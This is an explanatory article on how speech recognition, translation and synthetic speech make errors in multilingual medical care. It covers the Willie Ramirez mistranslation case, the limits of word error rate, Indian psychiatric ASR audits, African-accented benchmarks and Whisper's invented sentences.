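# Speech recognition, translation and synthetic speech in multilingual medical care: how errors arise and reach patients

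## How a patient's words reach a doctor in another language

In multilingual medical care, the patient and clinician do not share a language well enough to work in it. Hospitals have long relied on interpreters for speech and translators for writing. Software now does parts of both jobs. It can transcribe a patient's speech, translate the text, read the translation aloud, draft the medical note and print the instructions that the patient takes home. In the United States, 27.6 million residents aged five or over had limited English proficiency in 2023, according to *Acute‐Care Utilization and Cost Offsets Associated With Language‐Concordant, Pharmacist‐Integrated Care Management*, a study of care for high-cost patients. Many of them see a doctor without an interpreter. Flores (2006), in *Language Barriers to Health Care in the United States*, cites a 1996 study of emergency departments in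 which 46% of cases involving patients with limited English proficiency went ahead without one.

### The case of Willie Ramirez

The best-known American case of a misunderstood medical word happened in 1980 and involved no software. On 22 January, eighteen-year-old Willie Ramirez developed a headache, and an ambulance brought him to a South Florida hospital in a coma. His family thought a bad hamburger had made him ill, and their word for this was *intoxicado*. Helen Eby, a certified medical interpreter, explains in NPR's *In the hospital, a bad translation can destroy a life* (2014) that the word means having taken in something, whether food or a drug, that made you sick. The English word "intoxicated" is much narrower. The clinicians sent Ramirez to intensive care as a "probable intentional drug overdose" and called no neurologist or neurosurgeon for two days, while he was bleeding inside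 the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. By the time a doctor noticed the neurological signs, it was too late to prevent permanent damage. Ramirez was left quadriplegic, and the family settled for $71 million to pay for round-the-clock care. Most of these details come from Working Immigrants' *An intoxicating error* (2016), which summarises research by Gail Price-Wise, who spoke to Ramirez's mother.

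Other accounts differ on who used the word and how long the mistake lasted. In Flores's version, Ramirez told his girlfriend he was *intoxicado* before he collapsed, she and her mother repeated it to paramedics who spoke no Spanish, and the hospital spent more than 36 hours investigating an overdose. Van Kempen (2007), in *Legal Risks of Ineffective Communication*, says the mistake lasted nearly three days and that nobody in the emergency department spoke Spanish. According to Price-Wise's research, a physician from Bolivia, where the Cuban sense of the word is unknown, was present, and the mother spoke English. She told the doctor that the hamburger had "intoxicated" her son, and that there had been no alcohol and no drugs. If this account is right, the mother mistranslated the word herself, without an interpreter, and the diagnosis did not change even though she had explicitly ruled out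 alcohol and drugs.

*Intoxicado* (Zhang, 2017) quotes a passage from Price-Wise saying that the physical examination also pointed to an overdose at first. (That Ramirez could have walked out of the hospital had a neurosurgeon come earlier is the lawsuit's claim in this passage, not a medical finding.) The word "intoxicated" therefore fitted what the doctors already saw, which is probably why the error lasted so long. Software can make exactly this kind of error. "Intoxicated" is correctly spelled, grammatical and medically plausible, so an English-speaking doctor cannot tell from the English alone that anything went wrong.

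### From the microphone to the medical note

Most spoken translation systems are chains of separate programs. A patient might say, for example, *No tengo dolor de pecho cuando subo escaleras* ("I have no chest pain when I climb stairs").

The microphone converts the sound into a stream of numbers. A tablet at the foot of the bed also picks up alarms, the television and the patient's daughter talking. A program then detects where speech starts and stops. If it detects the start a fraction of a second late, it cuts off the first syllable, which in the patient's sentence is *No*.

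The next step is speech recognition, which turns recorded speech into written words in the same language. The program divides the audio into short frames and measures the energy at each frequency in each frame. A neural network trained on recordings paired with transcripts then produces a likely sequence of words. The likelihood depends on both the sound and which words usually occur together, so a rare drug name can come out as a common word that resembles it. The program may also produce sentences that nobody spoke, which a later section discusses. The review *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare* (Briva-Iglesias, 2026) lists what makes real consultations hard: varied accents, noise, people talking over each other, unfinished sentences, distress, and code-switching (moving between languages within a conversation or a sentence).

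Machine translation software converts text or speech from one language to another. Here it works only from the recogniser's text. If the *No* is missing, the input is *Tengo dolor de pecho cuando subo escaleras*, and even a flawless translation will read "I have chest pain when I climb stairs". The text also lacks the speaker's tone of voice. *Tiene fiebre* can mean "she has a fever" or "does she have a fever?", and in speech only intonation separates the two, so the translation software depends on the recogniser to add the question marks.

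Speech synthesis, also called text-to-speech, works out a pronunciation and rhythm for the translated sentence and then generates the audio. It can mispronounce a drug name or run two numbers together, and it reads an incorrect sentence as smoothly as a correct one. The doctor's reply goes through the same steps to reach the patient in their own language. LingualAI, a system from UTHealth in Texas, uses these steps and is described in its own section below.

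The last step produces a written document, such as a note in the medical record or a sheet of instructions for the patient. The note may be drafted by an AI scribe, a system that listens to the consultation and writes it up. A spoken error may be corrected because the patient looks puzzled or gives an answer that doesn't fit the question, but a written error reaches people who were not in the room. In Ramirez's case, the diagnosis of overdose went with him to intensive care.

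The alternative is a single model that takes in speech in one language and generates speech in the other. Developers train it on matched recordings, and it doesn't have to produce text in between, although some designs do. The model can use pitch, pauses and emphasis, which a chain discards at the first step, and a mistaken word never becomes the only input to later steps. But it can still drop a "no", and the loss is harder to trace. With a chain, a bilingual reviewer can compare the Spanish transcript with the English translation and find the step that failed. If the model produces no text, the reviewer has to listen to both recordings and will learn only that the output was wrong. There is little evidence from clinics for choosing between the two designs. Briva-Iglesias finds the research on speech translation in healthcare thinner and harder to interpret than that on written translation,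 and notes that most work on spoken tools has concerned aids for human interpreters.

### Word error rate and what it misses

Developers usually grade the recognition step by its word error rate. They line up the recogniser's transcript with a careful human transcript, find the smallest number of changes that turns one into the other, and divide by the length of the human version:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

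S is the number of words the recogniser substituted, D the number it deleted, I the number it inserted, and N the number of words actually spoken. Because insertions count as errors, the rate can exceed 100%.

If a patient says "I have no chest pain when I climb stairs" and the recogniser drops "no", it has deleted one of nine words, a word error rate of 11%. Dropping the second "I" instead gives the same rate, but any reader will understand "I have no chest pain when climb stairs". Without "no", the transcript reports a classic warning sign of heart disease that the patient has just denied. That is a clinically significant error, meaning one that could change a diagnosis, a treatment or what a patient does. In a consultation of a thousand words, the missing "no" adds only a tenth of a percentage point to the error rate.

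Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, tested whether word error rate reflects the clinical impact of transcription errors. They used 21 telephone calls in which an automated agent followed up patients after cataract surgery, and 21 mock consultations in general practice, all in English. Commercial recognisers transcribed them, Google's Chirp for the calls and Deepgram's Nova-3 for the consultations. Two clinicians then compared 298 patient utterances with their faulty transcripts and judged whether someone reading only the transcript would have understood the patient's condition differently, and if so whether the clinical impact was minimal or significant. Word error rate matched these judgements poorly, as did a range of other automatic scores, including ones designed to compare meaning. In one example, the transcript changed "there is some extra bleeding" to "there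 isn't some extra bleeding", and in another it changed "some mild pain" to "no mild pain".

The clinicians agreed on only 79% of the pairs before they met to resolve their differences. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the disputes were over whether an error had no impact or a minimal one, so the final labels are more reliable for serious errors than for small ones. Ellis and colleagues also had a large language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, do the same task, and report 90% accuracy and a kappa of 0.816. Its scores are higher than the clinicians' but not directly comparable, because the model was scored against the labels the clinicians had reconciled, while the clinicians were scored against each other's initial judgments. The held-out test set also had just 50 pairs, and most errors in the collection had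 no impact, so the set can't have contained many dangerous ones. Several of the researchers work for Ufonia, the company that runs the cataract calls.

A different remedy is to count medical terms instead of words. *The Multicultural Medical Assistant* (2025) uses a medical concept word error rate with the same form as the ordinary one:

MC-WER = (S_m + D_m + I_m) / M

Here M is the number of medical concepts in the human transcript, and the numerator is the number of concepts that the recogniser substituted, deleted or inserted. A concept of several words counts as one unit. One of the paper's examples is "diuretics" in place of "Dioralyte". Dioralyte is a rehydration powder and diuretics make the body lose water, so the mistake could worsen a patient's dehydration.

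*The Multicultural Medical Assistant* uses language-processing software to determine what counts as a medical concept. Behling (2026), in *MedWER*, objects that the fraction's denominator can then change whenever the maker updates the software. Behling's own measure uses a fixed public list of 19,373 drugs, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury. Behling developed it because a transcript can be 95% correct and still name the wrong drug.

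*Text-Only Domain Adaptation for Low-Resource Medical ASR* (2026) uses a third version of the measure for Hausa, a West African language. Hausa is low-resource, meaning that little recorded speech or text is available for training models. The measure is the share of 790 spoken medical terms that do not appear anywhere in the transcript of the same utterance. It does not penalise terms that the recogniser adds, so if a patient mentions a cough and the transcript has a cough and tuberculosis, the score is still perfect. The paper acknowledges this and advises reading the figure only alongside the ordinary error rates.

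None of these measures would catch the missing "no". "Chest pain" belongs on any list of symptoms, and "no" is on none of them. With a third transcript added, in which the recogniser hears "chess pain", the scores come out like this:

| Transcript | Word error rate | Medical terms wrong | Effect on a reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| I have chest pain when I climb stairs | 1/9 | 0 of 1 | Symptom reversed |
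| I have no chest pain when climb stairs | 1/9 | 0 of 1 | None |
| I have no chess pain when I climb stairs | 1/9 | 1 of 1 | Probably none |

The medical measure passes the dangerous transcript but fails one that most doctors would correct without noticing. It is still useful, because one drug is mistaken for another often enough to need a separate count. But a low error score is not evidence that denials, quantities or the side of the body were transcribed correctly.

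### How errors compound

Each of these measures describes a single step. Suppose that recognition, translation and synthesis each handle 95% of sentences correctly, and that errors at the three steps are independent. Then about 86% of sentences would pass through all three correctly (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857). In a medical history of forty sentences, about six would contain an error from at least one step. A question and its answer go through six steps in total, so both would be conveyed correctly about 74% of the time.

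The assumption of independence is often false, and it can fail in either direction. The exact rule is

P(all right) = P(R) × P(T | R) × P(S | R and T)

where R, T and S stand for correct recognition, translation and synthesis, and the bar means "given that". Independence amounts to putting a plain 95% in each place. In practice the same sentences tend to be hard for every program. An unusual drug name is hard to recognise, hard to translate and hard to pronounce. If the same 5% of sentences defeated all three steps, 95% would survive. If each step failed on a different 5%, 85% would. As long as the 95% figures hold for the conversation in question, the answer has to lie between those two, and 86% is close to the pessimistic end.

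But the figures may well not hold, because the developer may have measured the translator's 95% on edited prose. A transcript of speech is full of false starts and lacks punctuation, even when every word is correct. If the 95% does come from edited prose, P(T | R) is lower than the published number and the total can drop below 85%.

Later steps can also correct earlier errors or make them harder to notice. Translation software is trained to produce well-formed sentences, so it will often restore the missing "I" in "when climb stairs". It has no such reason to restore a missing "no", because the sentence is well formed without it. If the recogniser produces garbled text, a fluent translation can remove the oddity that would have warned the doctor. Briva-Iglesias calls the errors cumulative when AI scribes work across languages, since the scribe may be transcribing accented English, speech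 in the patient's language, an interpreter's rendering or another machine's output.

### What human interpreters get wrong

Errors accumulate in the same way when people interpret. Flores describes a twelve-year-old boy, whom he calls Raul, at a Boston emergency department with dizziness and a headache. No interpreter was available and the physician spoke little Spanish, so Raul interpreted for his mother. She said he had been *mareado*, dizzy. The physician asked whether she meant that he looked yellow (*amarillo* in Spanish), a sign of jaundice. Raul put the question to her, and she answered that he had been dizzy and pale, *pálido*. Raul then told the physician that he had been "like paralyzed".

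Two studies led by Glenn Flores are the usual benchmark for human interpreters. The first, published in 2003, covered children's consultations. It is the source of an often-repeated example in which an interpreter told the mother of a seven-year-old with an ear infection to put the oral antibiotic amoxicillin "in the ears". In that study, ad hoc interpreters (relatives, friends, untrained staff and strangers from the waiting room) were considerably more likely than professionals to make errors with possible clinical consequences.

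A second, larger study, *Errors of Medical Interpretation and Their Potential Clinical Consequences* (Flores, Abreu and colleagues, 2012), analysed audio recordings of 57 visits by Spanish-speaking families to the two largest children's emergency departments in Massachusetts. A professional interpreter was present at 20 visits, an untrained ad hoc interpreter at 27, and none at 10. The researchers counted 1,884 errors, about 33 per visit, and judged that 18% of them, about six per visit, could have had clinical consequences. That share was 12% with professional interpreters, 22% with ad hoc interpreters and 20% with no interpreter, so using an ad hoc interpreter did not visibly lower it compared with having none.

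Training made more difference than job title. Professional interpreters with at least 100 hours of training made a median of 12 errors per visit, compared with 33 for those with less. Of these errors, 2% had possible consequences in the better-trained group and 12% in the other. Years of experience showed no such association. As a rough estimate, multiplying the median by the percentage gives about one error with possible consequences every four visits for the better-trained group and about four per visit for the other. A translation program said to match "a professional interpreter" could be matching either group.

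The sample is small, and the interpreters were not assigned at random, so the hospitals may have called professionals to a different sort of visit. The percentages are shares of errors, so they alone do not show which group made more errors in total. Flores and colleagues also judged only the harm each error could have caused, and measuring actual harm would take another kind of study.

### Harm to patients with limited English

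The most direct attempt to measure injury is *Language proficiency and adverse events in US hospitals*, a study by Divi, Koss and colleagues from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. They collected 1,083 incident reports from six hospitals over seven months in 2005, 251 of them about patients with limited English. An adverse event here means unintended harm caused by care rather than illness, although hospital reports also include many incidents in which nobody was hurt. Physical harm occurred in 49.1% of the reported events involving patients with limited English and 29.5% of those involving English speakers. Among the events that caused physical harm, the harm was moderate and temporary or worse in 46.8% of those involving patients with limited English and 24.4% of those involving English speakers. Communication failures were involved in 52.4% of all reported events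 for patients with limited English and 35.9% for English speakers.

These figures are shares of reported events, not the odds that a patient gets hurt. The hospitals did not sort their admissions by language, so Divi and colleagues could not calculate how often either group suffered an event. Selective reporting might explain part of the gap. Events with "no detectable harm" made up 24.4% of the English speakers' reports and 10.8% of the other group's, as one would expect if staff tended to overlook minor incidents when they could not talk to the patient. One hospital supplied 157 of the 251 reports, and the forms rarely recorded whether an interpreter had been present.

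Yin, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Related Safety Disparities Following a Health Literacy-Informed Rounds Intervention*, avoid the worst of this problem by counting children instead of reports. Between 2014 and 2017, researchers at seven centres looked for preventable adverse events in 1,666 hospitalised children by checking records daily, interviewing families and asking clinicians. Two physicians then reviewed the suspected events and agreed on a rating. Before the intervention, 18.8% of children whose parents were most comfortable in another language had a preventable adverse event, compared with 7.6% of the other children. After adjustment for illness, length of stay, education and ethnicity, their odds were about 3.3 times as high as the other children's.

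The hospitals then introduced structured ward rounds, held with the family present and in plainer language. Afterwards the figures were 6.4% and 5.3%, a difference that chance could easily produce. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the first group had only 147 children across both periods and the study had no comparison hospitals that kept their old rounds. If most of the improvement is real, much of the danger came from how staff talked with families, which better translation alone would not fix.

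A 2024 meta-analysis by Chu and colleagues, summarised by Briva-Iglesias, found that adults who did not share a language with their clinicians had higher odds of readmission and of returning to the emergency department, and that the gap was smaller where they had verified interpretation. But *Associations Between Patients' Primary Spoken Language and Perioperative Outcomes After Hip Fracture*, which matched patients who spoke English with patients who did not, found no notable difference in deaths in hospital, readmissions or complications. One possible reason is that doctors can diagnose a broken hip from an X-ray, whereas they have to rely on the patient's answer when they ask about chest pain on the stairs.

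## Eight speech recognition systems tested on Indian psychiatric interviews

Psychiatrists depend on patients' answers more than most doctors do, because they diagnose mainly by interview and have few scans or blood tests to check the answers against. *ASR Under the Stethoscope* (Kumar, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2025) tested how well eight automatic speech recognition (ASR) systems transcribe psychiatric interviews in India. The interviews were in Indian English, Hindi, and Kannada, the main language of the southern state of Karnataka.

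### The recordings and the systems

The researchers collected 162 recordings at a psychiatric and neurological teaching hospital that mostly treats patients from poorer families. The interviews, 54 in English, 58 in Hindi and 50 in Kannada, involved 110 patients and 7 doctors or therapists. The median recording lasts 33 minutes and contains about 4,900 words. The team recorded on Android phones in busy wards and outpatient rooms, with no special arrangements to keep out noise. These conditions are closer to ordinary use than those of many speech tests, which use actors and quiet rooms. Two psychiatrists first listened to every recording to make sure it was intelligible, so the worst ward audio may be missing.

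For 103 of the recordings, reference transcripts already existed from earlier research, and two psychiatrists transcribed the rest.

Of the eight systems tested, Whisper large-v3 is a free recogniser from OpenAI, and IndicWhisper and Vaani Whisper are versions of it that Indian research groups adapted to Indian languages. Meta's Omnilingual covers more than 1,600 languages. Saarika 2.5 comes from Sarvam, an Indian company, and Google's speech-to-text is a commercial cloud service. Gemma 3n is a small Google model for phones and laptops, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is a large general-purpose language model that accepts audio.

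| System | English | Hindi | Kannada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2% | 18.5% | 35.0% |
| Sarvam Saarika 2.5 | 34.3% | 39.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 3n | 40.2% | 48.1% | 90.9% |
| Vaani Whisper | – | 43.6% | 75.4% |
| Omnilingual | 58.6% | 44.4% | 77.2% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 46.8% | 71.7% | 98.6% |
| IndicWhisper | – | 70.3% | 97.1% |
| Google speech-to-text | 74.6% | 85.6% | 94.9% |

Gemini's lead is so large that its error rate in Kannada is about the same as Sarvam's in English. Even so, its 14% error rate in English means nearly 800 errors in an interview of median length (5,550 words). Its Hindi result has some independent support. *Benchmarking Speech Systems for Frontline Health Conversations* (Dhanya E, Meena and colleagues, 2026) reports a word error rate of 19.6% for the same model on conversations between community health workers and villagers in northern India, which the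 workers recorded on phones in homes, clinics and meeting places.

Every system did worst in Kannada. Kumar and colleagues point to the smaller amount of Kannada training speech, regional accents and the lack of clear boundaries between spoken words. Kannada also adds many endings to its words, so one wrong ending makes a whole long word count as an error.

Some of the errors may only be differences in spelling. One Hindi-speaking patient in the audit, describing an evening drinking habit, uses the English words "time", "problem", "addiction" and "alcohol" inside Hindi sentences. These words appear in the transcript in Hindi script, where "alcohol" can be spelled *alkohol* or *alkohal*. The researchers removed punctuation and standardised numbers before scoring, but do not mention allowing for alternative spellings. In *Vimarsha*, Bhogale, Anand and colleagues (2026) built a test of 22 Indian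 languages for which human annotators listed every acceptable spelling, with an average of 1.5 per word overall and 1.9 in Kannada. They cite an earlier measurement in which accepting such variants lowered error rates by 6.3 percentage points. A reduction of that size would matter for Gemini's 18.5% error rate in Hindi, but a system at 95% would still have a very high error rate.

### Missing words and extra words

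Two systems can have similar error rates and damage a history in different ways. In Kannada, Google's system left out 84% of the words and got another 11% wrong. At that rate, the transcript of an interview of median length for Kannada (4,361 words) would have about 700 words, of which roughly 200 would be correct. Nobody would mistake that for a usable record. Whisper left out 39% of the words in Hindi, which is probably more dangerous because enough remains for the transcript to look like an interview. If a doctor asks whether the patient has thought about suicide this week and the recogniser drops the patient's "no", a later reader cannot tell whether the patient denied it, admitted it or stayed silent.

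An insertion can put words into the history that nobody said, such as a mention of a drink, a voice or a dose of medicine. Sarvam's insertion rate was 39% in both Hindi and Kannada. Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign of hallucination, in which the system either repeats a word over and over or produces fluent text during noise or silence (the next section explains why). They seem to have inferred this from the rate alone, but insertions can also have more harmless causes. If the recogniser splits one long word in two, the scoring software counts one substitution and one insertion. It also counts an insertion if the recogniser transcribes an "umm" that the psychiatrist left out of the reference transcript.

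Sarvam's figures are also hard to reconcile. Its three components in Hindi sum to 60%, while its total is 39%. The components are medians across recordings, so they need not add up to the total. But if the total were also a median, no component could exceed it, because the insertions in a recording can't outnumber all the errors in that recording. Sarvam's insertions exceed its total in both Hindi (39.15% against 39.03%) and English (36.87% against 34.33%), and Gemini's deletions exceed its total in English (18.58% against 14.15%). Perhaps the researchers pooled the recordings to get the totals, or averaged them in some other way. Sarvam's figure for insertions in Kannada, 39.03%, is also identical to its total for Hindi, which may be a copying slip. Google's and Whisper's components in Kannada add up almost exactly to their totals, so their deletion figures are more reliable than Sarvam's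 insertion figures.

The psychiatrists transcribed the interviews, but nobody in the audit judged which errors in the machine transcripts would have changed a diagnosis or treatment. Ellis and colleagues found that word error rate is a poor guide to clinical impact, so the audit cannot show that Gemini's transcripts are safe with a word error rate of 14%, or that Sarvam's are more than twice as dangerous at 34%.

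### Patients, doctors and education

To compare speakers, the researchers had to know who said each word, which required a system that timestamps every word. Four of the eight systems do this. The researchers used Sarvam, the most accurate of the four, so the audit has no comparison of speakers for Gemini.

Sarvam's median error rate was 56.75% for patients and 50.45% for doctors. The gap was about 11 points in Hindi, 10 in Kannada and 3 in English. A rank-based test gave a probability below 0.001 that chance alone would produce a difference this large. But the test assumes that the measurements are independent, and the same seven clinicians recur across the 162 recordings. If two or three of them speak very clearly or sat closer to the phone, that could explain more of the gap than any general difference between doctors and patients.

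In English, Sarvam made errors on 47% of patients' words and 44% of doctors' words, yet its error rate for whole recordings was 34%. The overall rate should fall between the other two. Dividing the transcript by speaker most likely created new errors. If a word's timestamp is off by half a second, the last word of a patient's answer can be assigned to the doctor's next question, and the scoring software then counts a deletion for the patient and an insertion for the doctor. Short answers would be affected most, because a larger share of their words is next to a change of speaker. Part of the gap between patients' and doctors' error rates may therefore come from this division rather than from speech recognition.

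(The breakdown by sex and role has worse problems. The median is 63.19% for male patients and 62.60% for female patients, and the median for all patients cannot be lower than both.)

The gap by education was similar in size, with an error rate of 43.15% for patients without a degree and 37.57% for graduates. These look like rates for whole recordings, including the doctor's speech, because the median for patients' speech alone does not fall between them. Much of this gap also comes from language. Two thirds of the patients in the English recordings had degrees, compared with about a quarter in Hindi and a fifth in Kannada, and Sarvam makes fewer errors in English whether or not the patient has a degree. The gap was 5.4 points in Kannada and 2.3 in Hindi, while in English the error rate was slightly higher for graduates. Weighted by the number of recordings in each language, the average gap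 is about 2 points, less than half the overall 5.6-point gap.

The regional comparison is based on even less evidence. Patients from southern India appear in 134 of the recordings and patients from western India in two. The high error rate for patients from western India speaking English, 60.76%, comes from a single recording, though Kumar and colleagues suggest that it arises because these patients often use abbreviations.

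### Why patients may be harder to transcribe

Several of the audit's explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not test them and say more analysis is needed. Some can be checked against larger studies of ordinary Indian speech.

Patients give short, broken answers, and these often contain the information the doctor needs. In one exchange from the audit, a doctor asks a patient to rate how important something is from zero to ten, and the patient replies "umm 10", then "10 to 10", then "10 by 10". Such answers give the recogniser hardly any surrounding words to use as context. *Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of length in 536 hours of telephone conversation. Amazon's recogniser had an error rate of 10.5% on stretches of speech longer than five seconds and 18.7% on those under two seconds.

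Psychiatric illness can change how people speak. People with depression may speak slowly, people in a manic episode may speak fast, and some people with schizophrenia invent words. No test here compares patients by diagnosis. The *Vimarsha* recordings contain some very slow speech, under two characters per second, and Bhogale and colleagues found that even their best system got 67% of it wrong. Koenecke, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective*, write that transcription errors by AI scribes put some patients at disproportionate risk, including people with psychiatric illness and people with speech disorders. They call for regular audits after the products go on sale.

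If the phone lay on the doctor's side of the desk, the microphone's position alone could explain the gap, but the audit has no data on this. Sound quality also matters. In the *Voice of India* calls, Gemini 3 Pro, a successor to the model in the audit, had an error rate of 13% in the clearest quarter of the audio and 23% in the poorest. The type of noise matters too, and its effect is sometimes hard to predict. Kumar and colleagues mention ceiling fans as a nuisance on the wards, but mechanical fans were among the easy conditions in *Vimarsha*. A ringing telephone pushed the error rate of Saaras, another Sarvam recogniser, to between 80% and 89%, while other systems stayed below 30%.

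The evidence is clearest for dialect, and it shows that a single error rate per language can hide large differences. IndicConformer, an open Indian recogniser, had the lowest error rates overall in *Vimarsha*, but its rate was 18% in the southern Karnataka district of Hassan and 55% in Koppal, in the north of the same state. Bhogale and colleagues suggest that contact with Urdu and Marathi has changed the northern dialects, though they did not test this. The psychiatric audit lists every Kannada-speaking patient as from the "South", without distinguishing these dialects. *Voice of India* also recorded high error rates among people who had moved, at 55% to 65% for speakers of Chhattisgarhi, from central India, who were living in Tamil Nadu in the south.

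Code-switching makes the recogniser choose between languages mid-sentence. Kumar and colleagues think patients switch languages more than doctors, who keep to predictable medical phrases, but they did not count switches in either group's speech. The patient who described his evening drinking used English for the words a psychiatrist would look for.

They also argue that developers train recognisers on too much scripted and read speech, which resembles a graduate's formal speech more than a village conversation. In *Vimarsha*, Gemini 3 Pro had an error rate of 22% on read sentences and nearly 39% on conversation. Its error rate was also more than five points higher for people with no schooling than for graduates. But the other systems in that comparison showed little or no gap between these groups, so poor results for less educated speakers are probably an avoidable fault of particular systems.

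### African-accented consultations

In India the language and the accent change together. *Afrispeech-Dialog* (Sanni, Abdullahi and colleagues, 2025) recorded 50 conversations, 20 of them medical, only in English, between speakers with African accents. Health workers played the doctor and the patient. The "patient" had a card that the "doctor" could not see, describing, for example, malaria with two days of fever and chills.

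All twelve recognisers tested made more errors in the medical conversations than in the general ones. Whisper large-v3, one of the best, had an error rate of 23.8% in the medical conversations and 19.2% in the general ones, compared with 16% on a well-known set of recorded meetings without African accents. Sanni and colleagues attribute the extra errors in medical talk to accented drug names, diagnoses and numbers. They may well be right, but the medical conversations came from one country and the general ones from three, so the mix of accents also differed.

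Turns were also much shorter in the medical conversations, at about 9 words compared with about 44 in the general ones, based on the averages in the paper. Three programs that work out who spoke when were wrong for 31% to 58% of the time in the medical conversations and 12% to 20% in the general ones. This makes it more likely that Sarvam's figures for patients and doctors include errors from separating the speakers, although only nine medical conversations had the timings needed for the test.

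Whisper scored 23.8% on the acted consultations with African speakers, about half its 46.8% on the Indian English interviews. Acted consultations have fewer interruptions and less noise than a ward, as Sanni and colleagues acknowledge, so the difference doesn't show that African accents are easier for Whisper than Indian ones.

The researchers also tested how the errors affect medical summaries. Nine language models summarised the conversations twice, once from a human transcript and once from Whisper's, and another model, OpenAI's o1, graded the summaries for symptoms, diagnosis, treatment and invented facts. GPT-4o's score fell from 72.9% to 71.0%, and that of the smaller Llama 3.1 from 69.4% to 62.4%. Two of the nine did slightly better with Whisper's transcripts. The losses are modest for transcripts with about one word in four wrong, so many of the errors must have had little effect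 on the summaries. However, an average score can hide a serious error in a single summary, such as a missing allergy.

*AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (Ashungafac, Sanni and colleagues, 2025) tested more recent systems on the same conversations and on about 25 simulated consultations from Nigeria. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a faster relative of the model in the Indian audit, had an error rate of 12.5% on the first set and 27.3% on the second. Sahara V2, which Intron Health trained on African English, had error rates of 12.0% and 18.1%. All the researchers work for Intron, which also collected the recordings, so independent researchers need to confirm the size of Sahara's lead. Most of the stronger systems had about twice the error rate on the second set, although both sets consist of African-accented English.

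### Newer models

Google and Sarvam have both released newer models since the audit. *Voice of India* includes Gemini 3 Pro and two unchanged models from the audit, so readers can compare the effect of a new model with the effect of different recordings.

| System | Hindi interviews | Hindi phone calls | Kannada interviews | Kannada phone calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (2.5 Pro, then 3 Pro) | 18.5% | 6.0% | 35.0% | 19.9% |
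| Sarvam Saarika 2.5 | 39.0% | 6.2% | 54.4% | 16.4% |
| Omnilingual | 44.4% | 13.7% | 77.2% | 39.2% |

Saarika 2.5 is the same model in both tests, but its error rate in Hindi is six times as high in the psychiatric interviews, so the difference in the first row is not necessarily a sign of rapid progress. The telephone recordings have each speaker on a separate channel, the researchers discarded the poorest audio and cut the rest into short pieces, and the scoring accepts alternative spellings. Gemini 3 Pro is probably better than its predecessor, but its 6% error rate in everyday Hindi doesn't show how well it would do on a ward.

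The problem also persists in quiet rooms. *The Second MLC-SLM Challenge* (Mu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 competition on ordinary conversation in 14 languages. The best system had an error rate of 14.9%, including words it attributed to the wrong speaker. Most of the speech came from quiet indoor settings, and the competition was not a medical test.

There is less evidence on how newer models perform in real clinical conversation. *SamaVaani* (Kumar, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2026) returns to psychiatric interviews in the same three languages and tries to reduce the disparities, but it again tests eight systems, including Whisper large-v3, Gemma 3n and Omnilingual. Saaras v3, a more recent Sarvam model than Saarika 2.5, has been tested on the Hindi community-health recordings, which mix Hindi with English and with dialects such as Haryanvi and Bhojpuri. Dhanya E and colleagues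 measured its word error rate at 24.6%, compared with 19.6% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best entry in their competition, a system that its developers had adapted to these conversations, reached 18.2%. Competing teams also gave Gemini 3 Pro the audio directly, but they used it to identify health topics and write summaries, so there is no word error rate to compare with Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

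## Sentences that Whisper invented

An insertion in a transcript can be a stray syllable or a whole sentence that nobody spoke. Researchers have studied invented sentences most closely in OpenAI's Whisper. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reported the first large measurement of them from outside OpenAI, using the version that OpenAI offered in the spring of 2023.

### The AphasiaBank recordings

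The recordings came from AphasiaBank, a research archive of interviews with people who have aphasia (a language disorder caused by brain injury, often a stroke) and with a control group without it. The speakers retold fairy tales, described pictures and talked about their lives, all in English. The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of audio into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each, 5,335 from people with aphasia and 7,805 from the control group.

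To find invented text, the researchers ran every segment through Whisper twice, in April and in May. Invented text, unlike correct text, tended to change between runs. For example, one speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The April transcript added text about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the May transcript added text about sticks dipped in egg wash. The researchers then checked by hand the segments where the two transcripts differed and contained more words than the speaker had said, and confirmed invented text in 187, or 1.4% of all segments. This is probably an undercount, because the method misses invented text that was the same in both runs.

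Some segments failed in one run and some in both, giving 312 faulty transcripts. Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of these harmful. Violence, sexual innuendo or stereotyping appeared in 19% of the 312, made-up names, relationships or health conditions in 13%, and false authority, such as a web address or thanks to viewers, in 8%. Some transcripts fell into more than one category. When a speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, Whisper added that the boy had "killed a number of people".

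"Harmful" here describes the content of the invented sentences, since the interviews were not medical and no one acted on the transcripts. In a medical record, an invented treatment might be harder to spot than an invented killing or "thank you for watching". When one speaker mentioned having been ill with "viral something", Whisper added that the speaker took "Hyperactivated Antibiotics". A doctor might notice that no such drug exists, but an invented course of penicillin would look like ordinary medical history.

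Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.019). Koenecke and colleagues suspected that pauses explained the difference. On average, 41% of a segment from a speaker with aphasia contained no detectable voice, compared with 15% for the control group. In their statistical model, an increase in silence from 15% to 41% went with about 28% higher odds of invented text, which is less than the difference in odds between the groups.

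*Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, suggests that silence doesn't fully explain the invented text. The team used longer segments from the same archive, transcribed in October 2023. They confirmed 56 cases of invented text, at least 0.9% of the segments, and 53 of them came from speakers with aphasia. Aphasia still strongly predicted invented text after they allowed for silence and background noise, though three cases in the control group are too few to estimate precisely how strong the link is. Koenecke and colleagues think that non-native speakers, who may also pause and restart, could face the same problem, but neither study tested this.

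OpenAI's updates reduced the number of invented sentences. In December 2023, Whisper still invented text for only 12 of the 187 segments. Chance variation between runs can't explain the drop, because Whisper had invented text for 125 of the 187 in both earlier runs.

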